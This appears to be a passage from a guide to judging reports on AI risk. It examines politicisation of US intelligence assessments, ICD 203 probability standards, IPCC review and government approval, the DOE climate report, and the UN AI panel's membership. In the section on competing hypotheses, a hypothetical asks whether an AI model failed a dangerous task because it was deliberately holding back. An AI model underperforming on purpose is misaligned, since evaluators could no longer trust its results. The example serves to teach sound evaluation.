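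The council answered on 26 February that the government did not control the gang. On 15 March, Trump invoked the law anyway and declared that the gang was acting at the government's direction. Five days later, the New York Times revealed the council's conclusion.

On 24 March, Joe Kent, chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence (DNI) Tulsi Gabbard, told the council's acting head, Michael Collins, to "rethink" the assessment. He wanted a new version by the end of the week, one that reflected "basic common sense". On 3 April, he wrote that it needed some rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS". Savage, Barnes and Haberman reported the emails in the New York Times that May, relying on people briefed on them.

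In its new memo, *Venezuela* (2025), dated 7 April, the National Intelligence Council kept its main conclusion. Its reasons, quoted in the Miami Herald, were that Venezuelan police had treated the gang as a threat, that the government both cooperated and clashed with armed groups, and that the gang was too decentralised for anyone to command easily. In May, Gabbard dismissed Collins and his deputy.

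Collins seems to have kept the main judgment but given way on the surrounding material. Curlee writes that Collins lost his job because he held firm, but The New York Times reports that Collins agreed to produce a new assessment and accepted some of Kent's edits, and that Kent was so pleased with the result that he ordered its declassification. Officials quoted in The Spokesman-Review said that Collins was trying to navigate the politics while protecting the council's analysis.

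The administration rejects the charge of politicisation. Gabbard's office called the reporting on the emails "false and fabricated", and told Axios' *Scoop* that it had dismissed the council's leaders for failing to keep political priorities out of their work. Kent wrote that his requests were not political, and his defenders say he wanted the memo to include more of what the agencies knew. The American Spectator's *US Intelligence Downplays Maduro Partnership With Tren De Aragua* accuses the memo's writers of slanting it against the president by leaving out the Maduro government's long history with criminal groups.

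A request to revise an assessment can be proper. *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers an innocent explanation for Kent's emails. Nearly four weeks had passed since the first assessment, and officials had new information from interviews with detained migrants. The FBI found the interviews credible, and while it agreed with the main conclusion, it added a dissent saying that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate. Most of the other agencies discounted the interviews because the migrants had reasons to say what their questioners wanted to hear.

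CSIS distinguishes between asking analysts to look again and pressing them for a particular answer. New interviews would have been a good reason to look again. But the reason Kent gave on 3 April was that opponents could use the document against his superiors, which has no bearing on who controls a gang. Unless the leaked extracts are badly misleading, they are good evidence of attempted politicisation. The final memo is equally good evidence that the attempt failed to change the main judgment.

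The dispute had a larger effect on later work. Gabbard began requiring that she or a deputy, William Ruger, approve every council report, and one intelligence official told Axios that very few reports were coming out as a result. Her office called such reviews standard practice. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) reports that after Gabbard resigned in 2026, the acting director, Bill Pulte, dismissed at least 21 of the council's career staff. *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) puts the total removed from the director's office at about 50 in under a week. Someone who read only the April memo would have seen careful, independent work and missed what happened to the people who wrote it.

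### Directive 203 as a checklist

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the intelligence failures over Iraq, Congress required the intelligence agencies to adopt common standards. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (current version 2015, with later amendments). Analysts must keep policy preferences out of their judgments and follow nine tradecraft standards. Five are especially useful for checking a report on AI danger.

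1. Do the authors describe the quality of their sources, including the sources' motives and possible biases?
2. Do they state how likely an event is, and state separately how confident they are in the basis for that judgment?
3. Do they separate evidence from assumptions, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong?
4. Do they assess other plausible explanations, and name signs that would make those explanations more likely?
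5. Do they say whether their judgment has changed since their last report, and why?

Likelihood and confidence are easy to confuse. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and seen about 5,000 heads can give the next toss a 50% chance of heads with high confidence. Someone who has just picked up a bent coin might also say 50%, but with low confidence, and ten tosses could change their mind. Two AI experts who both put a risk at 5% can also differ in how confident they are. Intelligence analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader could take "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" to mean that an attack is almost impossible.

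The directive also fixes the meaning of the words that analysts use for probability.

| Permitted terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

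These meanings can surprise people who don't know the scale. In the April memo, the council wrote that Venezuela's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating with" the gang. "Probably" means 55–80%, so the council was leaving a 20–45% chance that such a policy existed. Even experienced analysts writing under intense scrutiny can be less precise than their own rules require. The council also wrote that the government "is not directing" the gang's operations in the United States, and the grammar leaves it unclear whether "probably" applies to that too. Elsewhere the council called something "highly unlikely", which isn't one of the permitted terms.

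The scale works badly for existential risk. The AI Impacts median of 5% is the boundary between "almost no chance" and "very unlikely", and a reader would react very differently to those two phrases. The sceptics' estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, 0.12%, is below the bottom of the scale, which has no words to distinguish one chance in a thousand from one in a million. Authors who write about rare catastrophes should therefore give numbers. If they use only words, readers need to know which scale they are using, because the IPCC assigns different ranges to some of the same words.

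The April memo is a good model for handling sources and alternatives. According to CSIS, it has half a page on how the analysts weighed law enforcement reports, and it includes the FBI's dissent. It also lists signs that would change the analysts' minds, such as the government giving the gang weapons. CSIS adds that agencies tend to overvalue the intelligence they collect themselves. AI evaluators may well do the same with their own tests, so a report that discusses only its authors' tests deserves extra caution.

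Analysts must also make difficult judgments when customers need them, even when they might be wrong. An AI report that says only "we cannot rule out serious harm" would fail this standard, because that statement would be true whether the chance was 0.01% or 60%.

### One paragraph before and after correction

Suppose an AI company includes this paragraph in a report on a new model.

> Extensive testing shows that Model K is safe. We have high confidence that criminals are unlikely to carry out a major cyberattack with it, because it failed most of our exercises and our safeguards will prevent misuse. The risk remains low.

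An editor who knows the five standards asks the company's staff for the missing details, and they rewrite it.

> If our safeguards hold, we think it very unlikely (about 10%) that criminals will use Model K in its first year for a cyberattack that does over $100 million of damage. We have low confidence in this estimate. It relies on 40 exercises that our own staff designed and ran, and we will profit from the model's release. Model K completed 6 of the 40. It may lack the skill to do more, or it may have run out of time. When we tripled the time limit for 10 of the exercises it had failed, it completed 3. We have not tested whether criminals can remove the safeguards. If they can, our estimate rises to about 30%. In our last report, we gave Model J a 4% chance on the same assumption. Our estimate for Model K is higher because Model J completed only one exercise.

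"Extensive testing" hid who had done the testing and what they stood to gain. The original also did not separate confidence from likelihood, and its "unlikely" could mean a probability as high as 45% on the official scale. "The risk remains low" hid the fact that the company's estimate had more than doubled since the previous model.

The claim that the safeguards would prevent misuse was an untested assumption presented as a finding. Now that the company has stated the assumption, readers can replace it with their own. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that criminals will remove the safeguards should put the risk at 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%, double the company's main figure.

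The original authors also ignored an alternative explanation for the failed exercises, which is that Model K may have needed more time. If extra time helped with the other 24 failures as often as it did with the 10 retested, Model K would complete about 16 of the 40 exercises instead of 6. Ten retests are too few to settle the question, but the results are reason enough for the company to run more.

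The corrections made this paragraph less reassuring, but similar corrections would tone down an alarmist one just as well. If a safety charity wrote that Model K "could cripple the power grid", the same editor would ask how likely that was, whether the exercises resembled a real power grid, and how much of the charity's income depended on public concern about AI.

A dishonest company could still pass this audit by running 60 exercises and reporting only the 40 that went best, or by inventing the results. The standards are more useful for catching careless writing and subtle exaggeration than for catching fraud, and they give outside testers specific claims to check.

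### Tests of analytic techniques

The standards have probably improved American intelligence reports only a little. Curlee and Feinberg credit Directive 203 with making different agencies' conclusions easier to compare, but note that its main ideas were already in a 1949 book by Sherman Kent, a founder of the profession. A researcher who interviews analysts complains in The Cipher Brief that few of them routinely examine their own work, although they see some value in completing a Directive 203 checklist.

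Many analysts also learn structured techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to reduce bias. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a grid with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst adds up only the negative ratings, and the explanation with the fewest negative points ranks first.

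Ignoring the positive ratings can produce the wrong answer. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an AI model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because it was holding back. Four pieces of evidence fit lack of ability very well (+2 each) and neither support nor contradict holding back (0 each). A fifth counts against both explanations, but more against lack of ability (−2) than holding back (−1). Because the technique counts only the negative ratings, it ranks holding back first.

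Suppose that each of the first four pieces of evidence is three times as likely if the model lacks the ability as if it was holding back, and that the reverse is true of the fifth. If the pieces are independent, the evidence as a whole favours lack of ability by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 ÷ 3, or 27 to 1, even though the technique led to the other explanation.

Agencies adopted the technique long before anyone had tested it properly. Dhami et al. (2019) call its popularity surprising given how little research there was on whether it worked. In one experiment, 50 British intelligence analysts estimated which of four tribes a prisoner belonged to. Half had just learned the technique and had to use it. They were somewhat better at judging which clues were useful, but their final estimates were slightly less accurate than the other half's.

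That task gave the analysts exact figures, which real intelligence work rarely does. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore tested the technique on 227 people with evidence of varying reliability. Across the six published experiments, including these two, the technique had little or no overall benefit and may have done some harm.

Simpler methods have better results. In the experiment with the British analysts, the researchers cut the average error by 61% by adjusting each person's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging them across people. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of training in probability lowered the Brier scores of participants in forecasting tournaments, a measure of their error, by 6–11%.

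An AI report therefore deserves little extra trust just because its authors followed a structured technique. The completed grid may still be worth reading, since it shows which explanations they considered and lets a critic challenge individual ratings.

### Accusations of politicisation

People often accuse each other of politicisation simply because they dislike a conclusion, as Curlee notes, citing the political scientist Richard Betts. Officials can also use the standards to attack unwelcome work. According to a CIA press release (2026), the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports in February because they fell short of tradecraft standards and were not politically independent. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel from outside the agencies, had selected them after reviewing hundreds of reports from the past decade,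 and the CIA agreed after an internal review.

The CIA published redacted versions of three of the reports, which covered women in violent white-supremacist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic. Lawfare's *Pulling Reports Playing Politics* argues that the report on extremism fitted the stated priorities of both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration, so withdrawing it suggests an ulterior motive. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* warns that the retractions could teach analysts which conclusions are acceptable.

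The subjects of the three reports make that suspicion understandable but don't prove it, because a report on a politically awkward subject can also be badly written. If the board published its ratings for all the reports it reviewed, readers could check whether it had let through equally flawed reports whose conclusions the administration liked. Someone who accuses an AI panel of bias should likewise be willing to apply the same standards to a panel whose conclusions they share.

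An exaggerated accusation may still contain a valid criticism. Gabbard, in ODNI's *DNI Clapper to NSA Director Rogers*, called the agencies' assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election "manufactured". Curlee rejects this, noting that a bipartisan Senate committee had endorsed the assessment. Yet she accepts that Ratcliffe's review found real faults in it. The analysts had too little time, and their superiors included an unreliable dossier over the objections of senior staff. Those faults justify less confidence in the assessment, but they are far from proof that anyone invented it.

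### The ombudsman's position

Analysts who think someone has distorted their work can complain to an ombudsman. Under Directive 203, the ombudsman for all the agencies operates independently, keeps complaints confidential and holds no other post in the director's office. But the ombudsman reports to the Deputy Director for Mission Integration, the post Ruger held when Gabbard gave him the power to approve the council's reports. An analyst who thought Ruger had blocked a report for political reasons would have had to complain to someone who worked for him.

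The system can work when the people in it behave well. In 2020 analysts complained that their superiors were distorting assessments of Russian and Chinese interference in that year's election. Most had already asked their own managers for help, without success. Zulauf's inquiry led to the officials he worked for, including Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence. Zulauf told him in person that Ratcliffe had broken the law and the agencies' own rules, and carried a signed letter of resignation in case Ratcliffe tried to fire him. Ratcliffe instead let the report go to Congress unchanged.

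That outcome depended on one official's courage and another's restraint. Curlee proposes giving the ombudsman direct access to the congressional committees that oversee intelligence, and requiring written notice before anyone can remove the ombudsman. An AI laboratory or government institute could similarly have its internal critic report to an outside board instead of the executive who approves its publications.

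Zulauf's findings were awkward for both the Trump administration and the intelligence analysts. The New York Times reported in its headline that the administration had politicised intelligence. The Washington Examiner's headline was *Intelligence analysts downplayed Chinese election influence to avoid supporting Trump policies*. Both headlines reflected findings in the same report, because Zulauf counts it as politicisation when either analysts or political appointees alter analysis to support or oppose a policy.

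More recent evidence about pressure on analysts is hard to judge. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic about an annual survey by the CIA's ombudsman. According to people familiar with the results, the number of employees worried about political influence on analysis has risen significantly since Trump's return to office. But the CIA has not published the survey, and the article does not give the number of respondents. Because the survey was voluntary, worried employees may have been more likely to respond, a weakness it shares with the polls of AI researchers.

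The 2020 inquiry also showed that auditing finished texts can miss problems in how they were produced. For the inquiry, specialists in the director's office checked the published reports against the tradecraft standards and found no sign of politicisation. The problems were in the editing and the delays. For example, an acting director held up a memo for weeks, and officials made changes without going back to all the analysts. Finding these problems required the drafts, the emails and interviews with the people involved.

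## Trace what review and government approval change, using the IPCC record

Outsiders can see most of the drafts behind a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but seldom those behind an intelligence report. The IPCC is a United Nations body through which governments commission volunteer scientists to review climate research. It publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so readers can check what changed and often why.

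Each assessment has three main reports, from Working Group I (physical science), Working Group II (impacts) and Working Group III (ways to cut emissions). Each report is thousands of pages long and has a short Summary for Policymakers, which is the only part most officials read.

### From first draft to approved summary

In Appendix A to the Principles Governing IPCC Work, the IPCC (2013) sets out the procedure, which has six main steps.

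1. Invited experts draft an outline, and governments approve it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The working group's bureau, a committee of scientists whom governments elect, makes the selection and can add other experts. It must aim for a range of views, regions and experience.
3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts review it, normally for eight weeks.
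4. Experts and governments review a second draft. Each government sends one combined set of comments.
5. The authors write the final draft, and governments comment in writing on the summary.
6. Government delegates meet the authors and approve the summary line by line. They accept the long chapters as a whole, without debating each sentence.

Anyone who declares relevant expertise can register as a reviewer. Working Group I received about 78,000 comments on the drafts of its 2021 report, more than 300 for each of its 234 authors. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors consider every substantive comment and describe genuine controversies. The authors have the final say, but they must record scientifically valid views that they can't reconcile with the consensus.

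Governments have some influence at nearly every step. IPCC rules let authors change a chapter after governments have accepted it, if the change makes the chapter consistent with the approved summary. They must list these changes in writing, and a reader who suspects that politics has altered the science should look at that list first.

### The Himalayan glacier error

In 2007, Working Group II wrote that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The claim was badly wrong, and it came from a report by the environmental group WWF that no scientific journal had reviewed.

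After the error became a scandal in 2010, the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The resulting report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), traced the mistake through the published review comments. Six experts reviewed the passage in the first draft, and none criticised it. One reviewer of the second draft noticed that the text said the glaciers would disappear and then that 100,000 square kilometres of them would remain. The IPCC authors noted that they had "missed to clarify this one" and left the text as it was.

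Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University told IPCC authors that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya seemed to be growing and cited research. They replied that they had been unable to get hold of the papers. The review editors did not insist on a better answer.

India's government had more success when it objected that such a drastic conclusion in the draft summary needed a supporting reference and should otherwise be removed. The authors cut and reworded that part, and the approved summary doesn't contain the 2035 date. In this case, political review removed from the summary a mistake that scientific review had left in the chapter.

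The chapter had received 1,553 comments over the two rounds, so a large number of comments is weak evidence that anyone checked a particular sentence. It is more useful to search the comments for the claim that matters and see whether the authors gave a reason for rejecting any criticism of it.

This mistake could have happened without a political motive, but it exaggerated the danger, and it wasn't the only problem of that kind. The InterAcademy Council found that Working Group II had assigned "high confidence" to some statements with little evidence and to others too vague to refute. The council also cited a Dutch government agency's finding that the group's summary emphasized harmful effects more than the full report did, an approach governments had agreed to.

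### What the 2010 review repaired

The IPCC reports that it adopted most of the Council's recommendations in October 2010, and it finished the reforms in 2012. The table compares four of the recommendations with the 2013 rules and with the *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental negotiations.

| The Council recommended | The IPCC's response |
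|---|---|
| Stricter rules for sources that no journal has reviewed, and a label to identify them | The rules exclude blogs, social media, broadcasts and, in general, newspapers, but they don't require a label |
| Written comments from governments before the meeting that approves the summary | Adopted |
| An executive committee with three independent members, including people from outside climate science | The committee exists, but its members already held IPCC posts |
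| Numerical probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence | Authors state confidence in words and add a probability when possible |

Authors may still cite a report by a group like WWF if they check its quality, so the same kind of mistake could happen again. But the IPCC now has a procedure for correcting such mistakes. If the authors deny an alleged error, the dispute can go to at least three experts who did not work on the chapter. The procedure covers only factual errors that the authors could have avoided at the time, not differences of opinion.

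Review is still not fully independent. The Council pointed out that the co-chairs responsible for each report also chose its review editors. Under the 2013 rules, the working group's bureau selects the editors, and one editor for each chapter is normally a bureau member.

The IPCC also adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. In a draft, the IPCC (2011) defined a conflict as a current financial or other interest that could significantly impair, or appear to impair, someone's objectivity. The current policy (IPCC, 2024) covers the organisation's leaders, main authors, review editors and technical support staff. The IPCC's *COI Form* (2024) requires them to report later changes and asks about anything else in their background that others might think affects their independence.

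An older version of the form, the IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Form*, is marked confidential, so outsiders have little way of checking the answers. The IPCC (2018) reports that a committee reviewed all 45 forms from the panel's elected leaders in March 2013 and found no conflicts. That result is less reassuring because some committee members had complained that the forms contained too little information. The policy also doesn't cover the government delegates who approve the summaries, although a delegate from an oil-exporting country may have a stronger interest in the wording than any scientist.

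### What the IPCC means by "likely"

IPCC authors use fixed terms for probability, as American intelligence analysts do, but the two scales differ.

| Term | IPCC | American intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 80–95% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 5–20% |

The IPCC's likelihood terms cover overlapping ranges. An outcome with a 97% probability counts as "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely" (above 95%), so a cautious author can pick the weakest term without writing anything false. The rules for intelligence analysts don't allow them to call the same outcome "likely".

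Confidence is a separate judgment from likelihood, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. In 2007, "high confidence" also meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being right, which made the two hard to tell apart. The InterAcademy Council gave the example of having very high confidence that rolling a double six is extremely unlikely, and asked why anyone wouldn't just say it is extremely unlikely. Confidence now runs from "very low" to "very high", without numbers.

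### The 2014 dispute over country groups

The best-known case of governments cutting an IPCC summary happened in Berlin in April 2014, when delegates from 107 countries met to approve Working Group III's text. Several figures in the draft showed emissions for each of the World Bank's four country income groups.

The authors defended the income groups on scientific grounds. They said that researchers often use income and that it determined a country's emissions more than any other indicator they had assessed. Several developing countries objected that other factors mattered too and that sorting countries by income at a single date biased the results. They also feared that other governments would use the figures against them in the talks that led to the Paris Agreement in 2015.

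A smaller group argued about this over three days without reaching agreement. The meeting then deleted every figure that used the income groups, a figure that grouped emissions by region, and the related paragraphs. Some delegates proposed keeping references to the chapters containing the material, but China, India, Saudi Arabia and others opposed this, and the meeting deleted those too.

The objection about dates had some substance. Three of the report's authors, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, sorted countries by income in two ways, according to a press release reposted by Energy Daily. When they used recent incomes, upper-middle-income countries accounted for 75% of the rise in emissions between 2000 and 2010. When they used incomes from 2005, lower-middle-income countries accounted for about three-quarters of it. The results differed partly because China did not join the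 upper-middle group until 2010.

The emissions were the same in both versions, but the political message changed. The 75% figure could suggest that upper-middle-income countries should accept limits on their emissions, while the version with 2005 incomes could suggest that poorer countries needed money and technology to develop cleanly. In *Political implications of data presentation* (2014), Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha therefore reject the simple story that governments overreached. They argue that shielding the process from governments would probably make the reports less relevant to policy.

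Their argument is a good reason to show both versions or to explain the choice of year in a footnote. It is a weaker reason to remove the figures, and it does not justify removing the references to the chapters.

Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the working group, denied that the document had become a summary *by* policymakers (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, 2014). He thought new procedures alone would not solve the underlying difficulty, because facts and values are hard to separate in assessments of policy.

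Robert Stavins, who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, was more critical. *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014) describes how delegates treated the part of the summary based on his chapter. In a follow-up, *Understanding the IPCC*, he writes that governments removed much of the text because it conflicted with their negotiating positions, not because they doubted the science. Stavins was defending his own work, but the co-chairs called his questions relevant and important in *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (IPCC, 2014).

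The cuts applied only to the summary. The full chapters and a longer Technical Summary kept the material, so anyone can see what governments removed. Without those documents, the only evidence of political influence would be the participants' conflicting memories.

### Drafts and approved summaries compared

A rule of consensus tends to favour vague wording and deletions because a single delegation can block a sentence. Suppose each of the 107 delegations in Berlin independently had a 1% chance of refusing to accept a sentence. The chance that at least one would refuse is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁷, or about 66%. The InterAcademy Council suggests that governments' political agendas might cancel each other out, which could happen if the text reflected their average opinion instead of needing every delegation's agreement.

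In practice, delegates usually compromise. The table shows how three other sentences about greenhouse gas emissions changed in Berlin, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

| Draft | Approved text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions rose faster in 2000–2010 than in each of the previous three decades | Emissions kept rising from 1970 to 2010, with larger increases towards the end | Vaguer |
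| Fossil fuels caused 80% of the growth in 2000–2010 | Fossil fuels and industrial processes caused about 78% of the growth in 1970–2010, and a similar share in 2000–2010 | Less focus on the last decade |
| Energy supply and industry caused about 75% of the growth in 2000–2010 | Energy supply caused 47%, industry 30%, transport 11% and buildings 3% | More detailed |

Saudi Arabia had asked for changes to all three. It wanted the sentence about fossil fuels to cover a longer period, and the text to mention sectors besides energy and industry. The approved versions partly met these requests but kept the main findings. The vaguer wording about decades mattered little, because delegates also approved a sentence stating that emissions grew by 2.2% a year in 2000–2010, up from 1.3% in 1970–2000.

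*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the drafts and final versions of all eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments. It reports that every summary got longer, by 17% to 53%. Working Group III's 2014 summary was one of two with unusually heavy cuts, losing about 33 words for every 100 it gained. Its section on international cooperation, the one Stavins complained about, shrank from 677 words to 233.

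Government approval did not always shorten the text on controversial findings. In 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed Working Group I's text on cumulative emissions. That text led to the idea of a "carbon budget", the total carbon dioxide the world can emit before passing a given temperature. *Changing climate change* reports that the chapter's authors had expected resistance and prepared support for each sentence. The passage grew by 90%, from 145 words to 275.

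Mach and colleagues also examined all 886 changes to Working Group II's 2014 summary. The IPCC authors made 598 of them, about two-thirds, before the approval meeting in response to governments' written comments, most often to improve clarity, rigour or explanation. The other 288 came during the meeting, where policy relevance and the choice of examples mattered more.

This is good evidence that governments don't usually strip the summaries of substance, but weaker evidence that they don't slant them, because a text can get longer and more reassuring at the same time. The researchers who judged the purpose of each change had also worked on that summary. A stronger test would be to show outside readers the draft and approved versions of each sentence, unlabeled, and ask which is more alarming. If governments were slanting the text, readers would consistently choose either the drafts or the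 approved versions.

Readers also need the draft summary to tell whether governments removed anything from the final one. In 2022, The New Republic contrasted Working Group III's full report with its summary, which had little direct language about phasing out coal, oil and gas. But a 63-page summary has to omit most of a report of nearly 3,000 pages, and the authors might have left that language out before any government saw it.

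*The Politics of Approval* calculates that 14 countries supplied 60% of the scientists who drafted the summaries for the fifth and sixth assessments, and that the United States, Germany and Britain supplied 34%. For countries with few authors, the approval meeting is one of the main chances to challenge how others have framed the evidence. Some changes that look like political interference may therefore correct an earlier bias.

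### Whether the process makes reports too cautious

*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argues that climate scientists lean towards the less dramatic answer, because their profession values restraint and because they fear accusations of alarmism. Critics often accuse them of exaggerating. If the paper is right, honest experts could understate a danger even without pressure from a government or employer.

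Their best evidence concerns sea level. *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave, 2012) found that the sea had risen by about 3.2 millimetres a year since 1993, while the IPCC's best estimate for the same period was 2.0. The 2007 report's main projection, a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, also left out rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets. The IPCC explained that it did not understand those changes well enough to quantify them. It was honest about the omission, but a minister who saw only the range would have planned for too little sea-level rise.

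The IPCC's language also looks cautious. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, found that the average level of confidence in Working Group I's 2013 report was only "medium". Readers may take such terms to be weaker still. The InterAcademy Council cites research showing that people tend to underestimate the probability meant by a phrase like "very likely" and overestimate the probability meant by "very unlikely". Such wording could therefore make a remote catastrophe sound more probable than intended.

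There are good objections to the theory. Rahmstorf and his co-authors found that temperatures had risen about as fast as the IPCC expected, so its caution did not affect every forecast. *Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era* (Törnqvist et al., 2025) found that the IPCC's sea-level projection from the mid-1990s was also close. The middle estimate for the following 30 years was about 8 centimetres and the actual rise was about 9, although the projection had underestimated the melting of ice sheets. The glacier error and Working Group II's stress on harmful effects are clear examples of exaggeration.

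Medium confidence may also be the right level for a difficult subject. To show that the wording was too cautious, researchers would have to check how often the findings proved correct. Even this check would be hard to interpret with the IPCC's scale, because "likely" would still fit its definition if 95% of the outcomes described that way occurred.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Brysse and her colleagues make. IPCC authors seem to understate danger mainly when an important process is too poorly understood to model, as ice sheets were in 2007. When experts leave something out of an estimate for that reason, readers should treat its effect as unknown, not zero.

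### Five authors chosen by one department

In July 2025, the US Department of Energy published its own assessment of climate science, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen its five authors, John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. All five were already known for disputing mainstream views on how fast the climate would warm or how much harm warming would do. They concluded that warming might do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive cuts in emissions could do more harm than good.

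On the day the report came out, the Environmental Protection Agency cited it in a proposal to withdraw the agency's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. That finding was the legal basis for many federal limits on emissions, so a reassuring assessment was clearly useful to the government.

The report and the IPCC's assessments drew on much of the same research, which makes them a useful comparison.

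| | IPCC, Working Group I (2021) | Department of Energy (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 234, whom an elected bureau selected from many countries | Five, whom the energy secretary selected |
| Review before publication | Two open rounds, with written replies | Internal review by the department |
| Public record | Drafts, comments and replies | Public comments after publication |

More than 85 scientists replied in *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (2025), which Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp organised. Its more than 400 pages allege selective quotation and many errors in the DOE report. These critics were also self-selected, so their number is weak evidence, but readers can check their specific complaints. For example, Zeke Hausfather had found that most old climate models predicted later temperatures well. He objected that the DOE report used a single figure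 from his study's supplementary material to suggest that models were unreliable.

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the evidence separately. In *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025), their committee concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger.

Wright wrote in the report's foreword that he had picked its authors for their rigour and honesty and had not controlled their conclusions. The department said that its own scientists had reviewed the text and that the public comment period would allow wider scrutiny. Many climate scientists agree with some of the report's points, including that researchers have relied too much on a scenario with implausibly high emissions. The IPCC had also called such scenarios unlikely.

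Wright may well have left the authors alone, but he had no need to interfere if he already knew their views. In that respect, his panel resembled the CIA's Team B.

Two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued the department in August 2025 under a 1972 law that requires federal advisory committees to have balanced membership and hold open meetings. The department argued that the law did not apply to the group that wrote the report, then dissolved the group in September and argued that there was nothing left to decide. In January 2026 a federal judge, William Young, ruled that the department had broken the law in how it set up and ran the group. He did not rule on whether the report's claims about the climate were correct.

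### The seventh assessment and the American withdrawal

Governments can also influence an assessment by deciding when it appears. At a meeting in Hangzhou in early 2025, they agreed on outlines for the three main reports of the IPCC's seventh assessment but not on a timetable, according to CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion*. Many wanted the reports in time for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Others argued that a faster schedule would make it harder for developing countries to take part.

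Both sides had a legitimate argument, and both may have had a political motive, since a late report can't affect the 2028 review. In *Delays and Disagreements*, Merner (2025) adds that delegates in Hangzhou weakened some scientific language. She attended for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for faster action. Delegates again failed to compromise on the timetable at the IPCC's next session, in late 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

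The United States sent no delegation to the IPCC's meeting in Hangzhou. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. American scientists can still become authors, because observer organisations may nominate them and the bureau can choose people whom nobody has nominated. But if their government stays away, it will have no say over the wording of the summaries. If the seventh assessment's summaries differ in tone from the sixth's, part of the difference could come from a change in which governments took part in approving them.

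## Apply the checks to AI panels, government institutes and laboratories

The United States, which is leaving the IPCC, also opposed the nearest equivalent for AI, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the American delegation called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The panel published a preliminary report in July, and its first full report is due in 2027.

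### Who chose the UN panel

The vote is weak evidence about the individual members, because Secretary-General António Guterres had given the Assembly a finished list of 40 names. He chose about one in 65 of the more than 2,600 applicants, who came from over 140 countries. The panel's FAQ lists his criteria, including expertise, a mix of disciplines, regional balance and "due consideration" of governments' nominations, but does not include their weights. To test the selection for bias, a researcher could compare what the 40 had written about AI's dangers before 2026 with the writings of a random sample of the other qualified applicants.

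Four members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The panel's *Panel Members* identifies the companies as Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. That count omits other ties. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Yutaka Matsuo chairs the Japanese government's expert committee on AI strategy. Ukraine abstained in the vote and raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia.

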